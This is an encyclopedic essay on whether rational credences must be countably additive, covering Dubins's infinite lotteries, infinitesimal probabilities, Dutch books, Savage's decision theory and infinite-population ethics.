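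In 2014 Howson was still willing to keep the lottery, and instead gave up conditionalisation, the rule that when you learn n, your new credence in F should be your old credence in F given n. He used the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which says that if you know what your credence will be after you update it by a sound method, you should adopt that credence now. Suppose you know that you will conditionalise on the winning number. Then you know that your credence in G will be 1, so if conditionalisation is sound, your credence in G should already be 1. But you know that a fair coin toss decided between F and G, and it would be absurd to require certainty about the result. Howson concluded that conditionalisation is not sound in this case.

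In his posthumous 2024 paper, Howson calls giving up conditionalisation "a strategy of despair", because conditionalisation is how Bayesians learn from experience. The argument shows that the coin, the lottery, conditionalisation and reflection can't all be accepted together, but not which of them is at fault. Conditionalisation works whenever countable additivity holds, so it is more natural to doubt the lottery. Giving up the rule also leaves open the original question of what credence to have in F when you hear "7". You still know that 7 had probability 1/128 in one lottery and 0 in the other, and some credence in F has to follow from that.

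### Certainties that are jointly certain

Howson's later argument against the lottery starts from the old idea that the conclusion of a valid deduction is certain if its premises are. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", whatever follows from infinitely many premises follows from finitely many of them. Finite additivity guarantees that if finitely many propositions each have probability 1, so does their conjunction. Any first-order conclusion drawn from premises of probability 1 therefore also has probability 1, even if there are infinitely many premises.

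But probability theory also deals with infinite conjunctions. "Ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses", "ticket 3 loses" and so on together entail that every ticket loses, but no finite number of them do. Howson adds a rule for such cases, which he calls C-minus, under which the conjunction of countably many propositions has probability 1 if each of them does.

C-minus excludes Dubins's credences. For each n, the probability of F given n is 0, so the proposition "if n wins, the lottery was not F" has probability 1. By C-minus, the conjunction of all these propositions also has probability 1. Since some number is sure to win, the conjunction entails that the lottery was not F. So F has probability 0, which contradicts the probability of 1/2 given by the coin.

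The rule alone also excludes the fair lottery. In that lottery, "ticket n loses" has probability 1 for every n, so by the rule "every ticket loses" would have probability 1, although one ticket is certain to win. Whatever number you name, the winning number in the fair lottery is greater with probability 1, and Howson thinks this is strange enough to remove any wish to keep the lottery.

A follower of de Finetti can answer that probability 1 isn't certainty here. Someone who thinks the lottery is fair gives "ticket 7 loses" probability 1, but she knows that ticket 7 may win. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, she would be 99.9999% confident that any given ticket will lose and certain that one will win, and nobody finds this incoherent. If probability 1 can fall short of certainty, infinitely many such small shortfalls might also add up to certainty that some ticket will win.

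Howson has to allow something similar. If someone picks a point uniformly from an interval, "the point is not x" has probability 1 for every x, yet the conjunction of all these propositions is false. He therefore restricts his rule to countable conjunctions, arguing that people can measure a point only to within some interval, and that one can't divide an interval into more than countably many smaller intervals. But deduction was supposed to justify the rule, and it has little to do with what people can measure.

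C-minus is also weaker than countable additivity. Howson infers this from a theorem of Alfred Horn and Alfred Tarski, but Dubins's example shows it more simply. If we consider only the winning number and not which lottery produced it, ticket n has probability 1/2^(n+1). These probabilities add up to 1/2, so countable additivity fails. But every ticket has a positive probability, so a claim about the number has probability 1 only if it is true of every ticket. A conjunction of such claims is also true of every ticket, so C-minus is satisfied.

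Even so, foregone conclusions remain. Suppose that F gives the odd numbers probability 1/2 and G gives them 2/3, so their overall probability is 7/12. The tickets can be grouped into pairs, 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. In each pair the odd ticket is twice as probable as the even one, so given any pair, the probability of an odd number is 2/3. You therefore know in advance that learning the pair will raise your credence in an odd number from 7/12 to 2/3. This is a much smaller change than from 1/2 to 1, but if Dubins's credences are wrong because you know in advance that you will revise them, these are wrong too. Howson leaves open whether to go further and adopt countable additivity.

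### Every ticket does better in the other lottery

Easwaran's second argument for countable additivity compares F and G without a coin or any updating. His Comparative Principle is that one lottery can't give every ticket a higher chance of winning than another lottery on the same tickets does. Pruss (2012) had made the same comparison in an argument against infinitesimal chances. If the principle failed, every ticket holder would prefer to be in the lottery with the higher chances, although both have just one winner. Easwaran adds that if the tickets were rival scientific hypotheses, a single piece of evidence could then confirm all of them.

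F and G together violate the principle, because ticket n has probability 0 in F and 1/2^n in G. Everyone agrees that G is a possible lottery, so Easwaran concludes that F is not.

The argument applies to every failure of countable additivity. If the tickets' probabilities add up to less than 1, adding half of the missing amount to ticket 1's probability, a quarter to ticket 2's and so on raises the probability of every ticket. The argument also excludes the draw that C-minus allows, because G doubles the probability of each ticket in that draw.

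A defender of F could point to groups of tickets. Someone who holds every ticket above 10 wins with probability 1 in F and 1/1024 in G, so she would much rather be in F. Easwaran considers a similar case and thinks it makes the problem for F worse, because each of her tickets is more likely to win in G. But de Finetti would say that the probability of a group needn't be the sum of its members' probabilities, so comparing individual tickets doesn't settle which lottery is better for someone who holds the whole group. The principle is more than a restatement of countable additivity, since it appeals to a judgement people make about lotteries without adding probabilities. It is harder to say whether that judgement is reliable for infinitely many tickets, because in the finite case it follows from finite additivity alone.

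Accuracy arguments compare credences by their distance from the truth, and they don't clearly favour G. De Finetti proved that credences violate finite additivity exactly when some alternative has a lower total squared error whatever happens. Summed over all the tickets in the lottery, the squared error of F's credences is 1 whichever ticket wins, since the only error is on the winner. G's total is 1/3 if ticket 1 wins and 5/6 if ticket 2 wins, but more than 1 if any other ticket wins. No other credences do better than F's in every case. To do so, they would have to give every ticket a positive credence greater than half the sum of the squares of all the credences. But that sum would then be infinite, because infinitely many credences would be above a fixed positive amount. The result is reversed if the squared error on ticket n is multiplied by 2^n, because G's total is then lower than F's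 by exactly 1 whichever ticket wins. But this measure gives far more weight to high-numbered tickets, and a person who regards the tickets alike has no reason to accept it. Howson, citing Pettigrew's 2016 book on accuracy, likewise concludes that these arguments need an additional assumption to reach countable additivity.

### Uniform draws from a continuum

Easwaran's principle does not rule out uniform distributions on an interval. No distribution can give every point of an interval a positive probability, just as no bookie could afford a premium on every point, so no rival can give every point a higher probability than the uniform distribution does. A rival can still give some points a higher probability. For example, it could give the point 1/2 a probability of 1/4, where the uniform distribution gives 0. Easwaran replies that the uniform distribution does better at other points in a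 different sense, since it gives positive probability to small intervals around them and the rival doesn't.

In *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*, DiBella argues that defenders of countable additivity can't separate the two cases so easily. He uses only the relation "at least as probable as", without numerical probabilities. He replaces countable additivity with monotone continuity, which says that if B is at least as probable as each set in a growing sequence, it is at least as probable as their union. Any comparisons derived from countably additive probabilities satisfy this condition.

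Suppose that all points from 0 to 1 are equally probable, and let B be the set of points strictly between 0 and 1. If we remove the point 0 from the interval that starts at 0 and stops just short of 0.9, and add the point 0.9, the new interval is as probable as the original and lies inside B. So B is at least as probable as the original interval. The same is true if we replace 0.9 by 0.99, 0.999 and so on. By monotone continuity, B is at least as probable as the union of all these intervals, which is B plus the point 0. Removing B from both sides leaves the empty set and the point 0, so an impossible event is at least as probable as hitting 0.

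DiBella rejects this result because of a principle he calls Weak Regularity, that an impossible event is never at least as probable as a possible one. He argues that if you should be as confident that a dart will miss 0 as you are of something you should be certain of, then you should be certain that it will miss, so hitting 0 isn't a possibility for you.

A defender of countable additivity can reject Weak Regularity, since the standard uniform distribution assigns probability 0 to both the impossible event and the point 0. In any case, DiBella's defence of the principle shows at most that no one is *required* to be equally confident of every point. He expressly allows that someone may be *permitted* to be. De Finetti needed only such a permission for the fair lottery, and his opponents deny it. So the argument doesn't show that their position would forbid uniform credences on an interval.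 It does challenge anyone who rejects F because a possible event shouldn't have probability 0, since the same objection applies to every point of the interval.

### Infinitesimal chances

If every ticket should have a positive probability, and no positive real number is small enough, one could use infinitesimals. Wenmackers and Horsten (2010) construct a fair lottery this way in *Fair Infinite Lotteries*. They start by counting a set's members among the first n tickets, as natural density does. Ticket 3 alone gives the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, ..., the even tickets give 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, ..., and the whole lottery gives 1, 2, 3, 4, .... They then treat each sequence as a single number instead of looking for its limit. Two sequences count as the same number if they agree at enough places. A free ultrafilter determines which sets of places are enough, and it always ignores differences at finitely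 many places.

The sequence 1, 2, 3, ... is then an infinite number, α. The probability of a set of tickets is the number assigned to it divided by α, so each ticket has the infinitesimal probability 1/α, and the whole lottery has probability α/α = 1.

Adding up the tickets' probabilities one at a time still doesn't get to 1. The total after any finite number of tickets is infinitesimal (after a million, it is 1,000,000/α), and the ordinary infinite sum doesn't exist. Wenmackers and Horsten use an extended sum that imitates finite lotteries. With n tickets, n probabilities of 1/n add up to 1, and since this is true for every n, α probabilities of 1/α also add up to 1. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Non-Archimedean Probability*, turn the idea into a general theory. Every set of outcomes has a probability, only the impossible event has probability 0, and a generalised limit of finite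 sums replaces countable additivity. This rule also applies to uncountable sets of outcomes.

In this construction, some probabilities depend on the choice of free ultrafilter. The odd tickets have probability 1/2 if the ultrafilter contains the set of even numbers, but 1/2 + 1/(2α) if it contains the set of odd numbers, because a count that stops at an odd number includes one more odd ticket than even. There are as many such fair lotteries as there are free ultrafilters, and proving that any exist requires a form of the axiom of choice, as does extending natural density to every set of tickets. Wenmackers and Horsten also give up the idea that renumbering the tickets leaves the probabilities unchanged.

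But infinitesimals don't remove Dubins's problem. Pruss (2012), in *Infinite lotteries and infinitesimal probabilities*, repeats the example with an infinitesimal chance for each ticket in F. With Wenmackers and Horsten's value, the probability of F after hearing n is 2^n/(α + 2^n), the formula for a finite lottery with α in place of N. Since 2^n is finite and α is infinite, this probability is infinitesimal for every n, so you know in advance that you will be almost certain of G. The extended sum doesn't help either, because it gives F its prior probability of 1/2 only by including all the positions up to α, and the positions that actual tickets occupy contribute an infinitesimal amount.

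Easwaran's principle also counts against infinitesimals, because 1/α is smaller than 1/2^n for every n, so every ticket is still more likely to win in G. Infinitesimals therefore resolve the objection that the parts don't add up to the whole, but leave the other two almost unchanged.

Timothy Williamson (not Jon Williamson, who gave the Dutch book argument) published another argument against infinitesimal chances in 2007. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever, and let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. The probability that every toss from the second onwards lands heads should also be x, because those tosses form the same kind of infinite series, starting a second later. The first toss lands heads with probability 1/2, so the probability that it and all the later tosses land heads is x/2. Therefore x = x/2, and the only solution is 0, even if infinitesimals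 are available. Howson (2019) disputes this argument in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*.

The argument assumes that two events with the same structure have the same probability. A believer in infinitesimals can deny this, because getting all heads from the second toss onwards includes the case where the first toss lands tails, and so is more probable than getting all heads from the first toss. DiBella adds that the assumption is natural if an event's chance depends only on its own physical circumstances, but not if chance is fundamentally a relation between events. The fair lottery raises the same issue. Moving every ticket up by one place turns the whole lottery into the tickets from 2 onwards, which have probability 1 − 1/α on Wenmackers and Horsten's account. The assumption would therefore force 1/α to be 0, but Wenmackers and Horsten had already given it up when they allowed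 renumbering to change the probabilities.

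## Choice and ethics with infinitely many possibilities

The standard theory of rational choice allows credences to be countably additive but does not require it. The American statistician Leonard Savage set out the theory in 1954. He started from a person's preferences among acts, where an act fixes an outcome for every possible state of the world. He laid down seven postulates for rational preferences and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy them acts as if she were maximising expected utility with finitely additive credences.

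Savage thought it "a little better" not to add a postulate that would settle whether probabilities must be countably additive. Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, finds Savage's mathematical reasons inconclusive.

One of Savage's reasons for not requiring countable additivity was that no countably additive probability treats all the positive integers alike. Liu replies that Savage was not entitled to this reason, because he had avoided de Finetti's assumption that every event divides into any number of equally probable parts. De Finetti had derived numerical probabilities from that assumption, and Savage thought one could fairly call it "flagrantly ad hoc". But Liu's reply is not very strong, since one can refuse to assume that equal divisions always exist and still want to permit a fair lottery on the integers.

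Savage also wanted every set of states to have a probability. If the states are the points between 0 and 1, length can be extended to every set of points in a finitely additive way. He cited a theorem that no countably additive extension exists, but the theorem assumes the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis (that no infinite set is intermediate in size between the integers and the real numbers). Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that with a weaker axiom of choice, and a further assumption about very large infinities, every set of points can have a length. A simpler solution is to assign probabilities only to the sets that have a length. Savage admitted that his theory would still work with this restriction, and Liu doubts that anyone can conceive of decisions that depend on the excluded sets. The restriction removes the mathematical obstacle to countable additivity but doesn't answer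 de Finetti's objection to it.

Savage's seven postulates do not imply countable additivity, so anyone who wants it has to add an assumption. C. Villegas showed in 1964 that monotone continuity, the condition in DiBella's argument about the interval, is enough, and Liu turns it into an eighth postulate about preferences. Suppose someone who believes the lottery is fair can win $1 by betting either on the multiples of 1,000 or on the first n tickets. She prefers the multiples of 1,000 however large n is, since they have probability 1/1,000 and the first n tickets have probability 0. The eighth postulate then requires her to like the multiples of 1,000 at least as much as a bet on every ticket, which is a guaranteed $1. She prefers the guaranteed $1, so she will reject the postulate, and the other seven do not require her to accept it. Finite additivity is also useful in decision theory. In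 *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019) prove very general minimax theorems by allowing merely finitely additive probabilities. These theorems concern choices that make the worst case as good as possible.

### A certain loss in two trades

Under the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's central ideas, you should prefer one act to another if you would prefer it on learning that an event happened and also on learning that it didn't. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, extend this to partitions with infinitely many members, provided each member has positive probability. They focus on the St Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite expected payoff, but the extended principle also applies to Dubins's example, where every number has a positive probability.

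In that example, a $1 bet on F is worth 50 cents before the draw, because a fair coin decides between F and G. After the draw it is worth nothing, whichever number wins. So a person with Dubins's credences would buy the bet for 49 cents, hear the number, and sell the bet for 1 cent. She is certain to lose 48 cents, and the other party doesn't need to know anything she doesn't.

The same problem arises without the coin. We can sort the tickets of the fair lottery into groups, each with one even ticket and infinitely many odd ones: 2 with 1, 5, 9, ...; 4 with 3, 11, 19, ...; 6 with 7, 23, 39, ...; and so on. The odd tickets together have probability 1/4 in the first group, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, while each even ticket has probability 0. A bet that pays $1 if an even ticket wins is worth 50 cents before the draw, but nothing once you learn which group contains the winner.

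De Finetti's restriction to finite sets of bets works well against some other books. Liu describes a version of one that Ernest Adams published in 1962, which uses the same mixture of F and G. For each n, the bettor receives 1/2^(n+1) dollars and pays, say, 75 cents if n wins. Every bet is favourable, but together they bring in 50 cents and cost 75. De Finetti held that a rational person need not accept more than finitely many fair bets at a given time, so the bettor could refuse this book. (Liu finds it a double standard to credit people with unlimited powers of deduction and then object that they can't place infinitely many bets.) But the person who loses 48 cents makes only one trade at each of two times. To fix the second trade in advance, a bookmaker would need a separate conditional bet for every number, but a bookmaker who waits for the draw needs only one bet.

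De Finetti can still say that coherence concerns a person's credences at a single time. People often buy something, learn more and sell at a loss, and nobody calls them irrational. But this person knows beforehand that she will sell at a loss.

Knowing this doesn't always help her. If the second offer will come only when she owns the bet, she can decline the first trade. But suppose someone will offer her a cent for a $1 bet on F whether or not she already owns one. She knows she will accept, and by her present credences that sale will cost her 49 cents on average. If she buys the bet now, she loses 48 cents for certain, which is slightly better. If she already owns the bet and expects an offer of a cent for it after the draw, she would also pay up to 49 cents not to hear the winning number.

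Howson's *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014) proposes giving up conditionalisation. This would block the second trade, because she could hear "7" and keep her credence of 1/2 in F. But then only three bets are needed to make her lose money however the draw turns out. Before the draw, she will sell for 1 cent a $1 bet on F that counts only if ticket 7 wins, since she is certain that ticket 7 would mean G. If 7 does win, she will buy the bet back for 49 cents. The third is a side bet that costs a tenth of a cent and pays 25.6 cents if 7 wins, which is fair by her credences. In total, she loses 22.5 cents if 7 wins and a tenth of a cent otherwise.

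### Gabriel's bets and Eve's apple

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) defends people who lose money in such ways. In one of its cases, God will pick one of infinitely many planets. The archangel Gabriel knows that God is fair and gives every planet the same infinitesimal chance. Satan numbers the planets and offers Gabriel a bet on each one. In bet n, Gabriel pays $2 if God picks planet n and otherwise receives 1/2^n dollars. As in Skyrms's version of the Dutch book, each bet looks favourable, but if Gabriel accepts them all, he receives less than $1 and pays $2.

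To explain where Gabriel goes wrong, they use a case without any probabilities. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. Whatever else she takes, she does better to take piece 1 as well, because adding one piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, yet if she takes them all, she has to leave.

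If Eve decides about all the pieces at once, she is choosing among sets of pieces. Every finite set is better than the set of all of them, but for every finite set there is a larger and better one, so she has no best option. She can still easily avoid the worst. Gabriel can do the same. Accepting the first ten bets brings him 99.9 cents unless God picks one of those ten planets, and accepting more is better still, as long as he stops somewhere.

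This is why Arntzenius and colleagues think Dutch books have no force in infinite cases. Dutch book arguments assume that bets which are favourable individually are also favourable together. The apple shows that infinitely many good deals can make a bad package even when nothing is uncertain, so there is no reason to expect that infinitely many good bets will make a good one. This objection is stronger than de Finetti's complaint that the premise begs the question, because it gives a case where the corresponding premise about deals is false.

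If Eve has to decide about the pieces one after another, she should commit to stopping after a million pieces, if she can bind herself. If she can't, and her present choice has no influence on her later ones, they conclude that she is rationally required to take each piece as it comes, and so she loses the Garden. In their view she suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational, since each of her choices was correct and there are no further rules for the sequence as a whole.

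They say the same about a bettor called Gretel, who loses $1 in two rounds because she knows that her credence will rise from 1/3 to 2/3 whatever she learns. Gretel should commit at the start to declining the second bet. The person who loses 48 cents in Dubins's example could likewise commit to keeping her bet on F. A complete plan has to cover every number that might win, so she faces the same problem as Eve. By her credences before the draw, buying the bet and never selling it is worth 1 cent. Selling only if the number is 10 or lower raises this to just under 1.5 cents, and a limit of 20 is slightly better, but if she sells whatever the number is, she loses 48 cents.

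If she can't bind herself, the comparison with Eve is less helpful. Russell and Isaacs point out that in puzzles like Eve's, every option is worse than some other, so we can hardly blame someone for choosing one that another beats. But someone who buys and always sells ends up 48 cents worse off in every case than if she had done nothing, and no other plan is sure to improve on doing nothing. The only remaining defence is that she can't control her later self. Russell and Isaacs object that this defence has nothing to do with infinity, since it would equally excuse someone who loses money over two rounds because she violates Savage's original sure-thing principle, with just two possibilities.

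De Finetti could accept that consequence, because his own argument for finite additivity uses bets made at a single time. It is harder to accept for anyone who defends conditionalisation or the sure-thing principle by showing that people who violate it lose money over time.

Arntzenius and colleagues admit another drawback. Gabriel can give himself almost any credence he likes that God picked an odd-numbered planet. If he sorts the planets into groups of five, with one odd-numbered planet in each, and asks God which group contains the chosen planet, his credence will be 1/5 whatever the answer. Other groupings could make it 1/3 or 9/10.

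### Prizes with an expected value of zero

The lottery also creates a problem for expected value in a single choice. Suppose you are offered a million dollars if any of a thousand particular tickets wins. If every ticket has probability zero, so do the thousand together, and the offer has the same expected value as no offer. But the offer can't leave you worse off and might make you rich. Vallentyne (2000), in *Standard Decision Theory Corrected*, concludes that expected value with real-valued probabilities gives the wrong answer here, though only by an infinitesimal amount.

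He proposes to compare options using finite lotteries. One option is better than another if, for some finite set of tickets, it is better in every finite fair lottery that includes those tickets. Holding a thousand tickets is therefore better than holding none, and holding tickets 2 and 3 is better than holding ticket 1. He also requires the advantage in a lottery of n tickets to be at least k/n, for some fixed positive k. Without this condition, a prize of 1 on ticket 1 would count as better than prizes of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for the other tickets, although those prizes add up to 1.

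The method ranks the multiples of 3 above the multiples of 6, but doesn't rank the multiples of 3 against the multiples of 19. If the multiples of 3 are ahead in a finite lottery, adding enough multiples of 19 puts them behind. Vallentyne thinks the method is right not to rank them. Rearranging the tickets, as in Bartha's example, can make either set more likely to win, and if you know only that any two tickets are equally likely, you don't know how they are arranged.

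Vallentyne accepts dominance over individual tickets: an option is better than another if it pays at least as much whichever ticket wins and more for some ticket. But he rejects dominance over groups of tickets. One can sort the tickets into threes such as {1, 3, 6}, {2, 9, 12} and {4, 15, 18}, with two multiples of 3 in each, and within every group the multiples of 3 do at least as well as the multiples of 19. One can also sort them into {1, 19, 38}, {2, 57, 76} and so on, which gives the opposite result. Reasoning group by group would therefore make each set of multiples better than the other. Anyone who accepts the fair lottery has to give up such reasoning, which a defender of countable additivity can count against the lottery.

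The problem of zero expected value doesn't favour countable additivity in the same way, since it also arises for a prize for drawing one exact point from an interval.

### Drawing a person from an infinite population

Similar questions come up in ethics. Physicists take seriously the hypothesis that space is infinite, in which case there are probably infinitely many people. Vallentyne's principles resemble ones that he and Shelly Kagan proposed in 1997 for comparing worlds with value at infinitely many times or in infinitely many people. *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell 2024) also treats people and possible states of the world in parallel.

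One way to judge a society impartially is to ask what prospects someone would have if they were equally likely to be anyone in it. With infinitely many people, this is a fair lottery with people as tickets. In a version of Bartha's reordering example that uses people instead of tickets, persons 1, 5, 9, ... have good lives and everyone else has a bad one. A person drawn fairly has a 1/4 chance of a good life if people are counted in numerical order, but a 1/2 chance if they are counted in Bartha's other order, although the people and their lives are the same.

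The order can also change which of two worlds is better. Suppose persons 3, 6, 9, ... have the good lives in a second world. The chance of a good life there is 1/3 in both orders, so the second world is better than the first in one order and worse in the other. One could fix an order by counting outwards from some place, but then the value of a world would depend on where its people live.

Hong and Russell accept that it doesn't matter if two people swap lives. They note that extending this to unlimited rearrangements, though natural, conflicts with the idea that a change is good if everyone gains from it. They cite an example from Joel Hamkins and Barbara Montero in which there is one person at every whole-number level of wellbeing, including negative levels, and each person moves up one level. Everyone is better off, but there is still exactly one person at each level, so rearranging the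 original lives would have produced the same distribution.

A fair draw has a second drawback as a measure of worlds, which is Vallentyne's problem again. Each person has probability zero of being drawn, so saving a thousand lives doesn't change the chance of drawing a good life. A countably additive draw can avoid this, but only by favouring some people over others. Economists use a similar method, called social discounting, which multiplies each person's wellbeing by a weight, with weights that have a finite sum. Hong and Russell call it "wildly unfair", because any benefit to one person, however small, outweighs giving the best possible life to everyone in some infinite group.

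### Equal and risky, or unequal and safe

Hong and Russell also describe a conflict that arises without any fair lottery. Hilbert owns a hotel with one room for every positive integer and one guest in each room. He can make his guests happy in two ways. Under "Equal and Risky", he tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n tosses, every guest gets 2^n units of happiness. Under "Unequal and Safe", the guest in room n gets 2^n units for certain.

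For each guest, the risky option has an infinite expectation (1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + ..., or 1 + 1 + 1 + ...), while the safe option offers a fixed finite amount. So the risky option seems better for everyone. But if heads first comes on the third toss, the risky option gives everyone 8 units, while the safe option gives less than that to only two guests and more to infinitely many. However many tosses it takes, the safe option gives less to only finitely many guests and more to infinitely many, so it is sure to turn out better overall.

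A similar problem arises without unlimited amounts of happiness, in a case where each guest gets at most one cake. The guests form two teams, each divided into cohorts numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with 2^(n²) people in cohort n. Under the first scheme, a coin picks a team, and if heads first comes on toss n of another coin, everyone in cohort n of that team gets a cake. Under the second scheme, everyone in cohort n of both teams gets a cake if heads first comes on toss n + 1. Each person in cohort n has a 1/2^(n+1) chance of a cake under either scheme, so nobody has reason to prefer one to the other. Yet the first scheme always hands out more cakes: 2 against 0 if heads first comes on the first toss, 16 against 4 on the second, and 512 against 32 on the third.

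From this pattern they prove that four principles are inconsistent:

- If one option is at least as good as another for every person, it is at least as good overall.
- If one option is sure to turn out better than another, it is better.
- For any benefits to finitely many people, there are benefits to finitely many others that would be better overall.
- A person can make up for losing a chance of something good by getting at least as large a chance of something else.

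Requiring probabilities over states of the world to be countably additive doesn't prevent the conflict. The number of tosses follows the geometric lottery, so the probabilities in both stories are already countably additive. Giving up countable additivity doesn't prevent the conflict either, because Hong and Russell prove a second theorem that uses only comparisons of probability and assumes, roughly, that one can always toss another coin.

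Social discounting gives people unequal weights. If each person's wellbeing lies between fixed limits, it satisfies every principle except the one about benefits to others, because benefits to people far enough down the list count for too little to outweigh a benefit to someone near the top.
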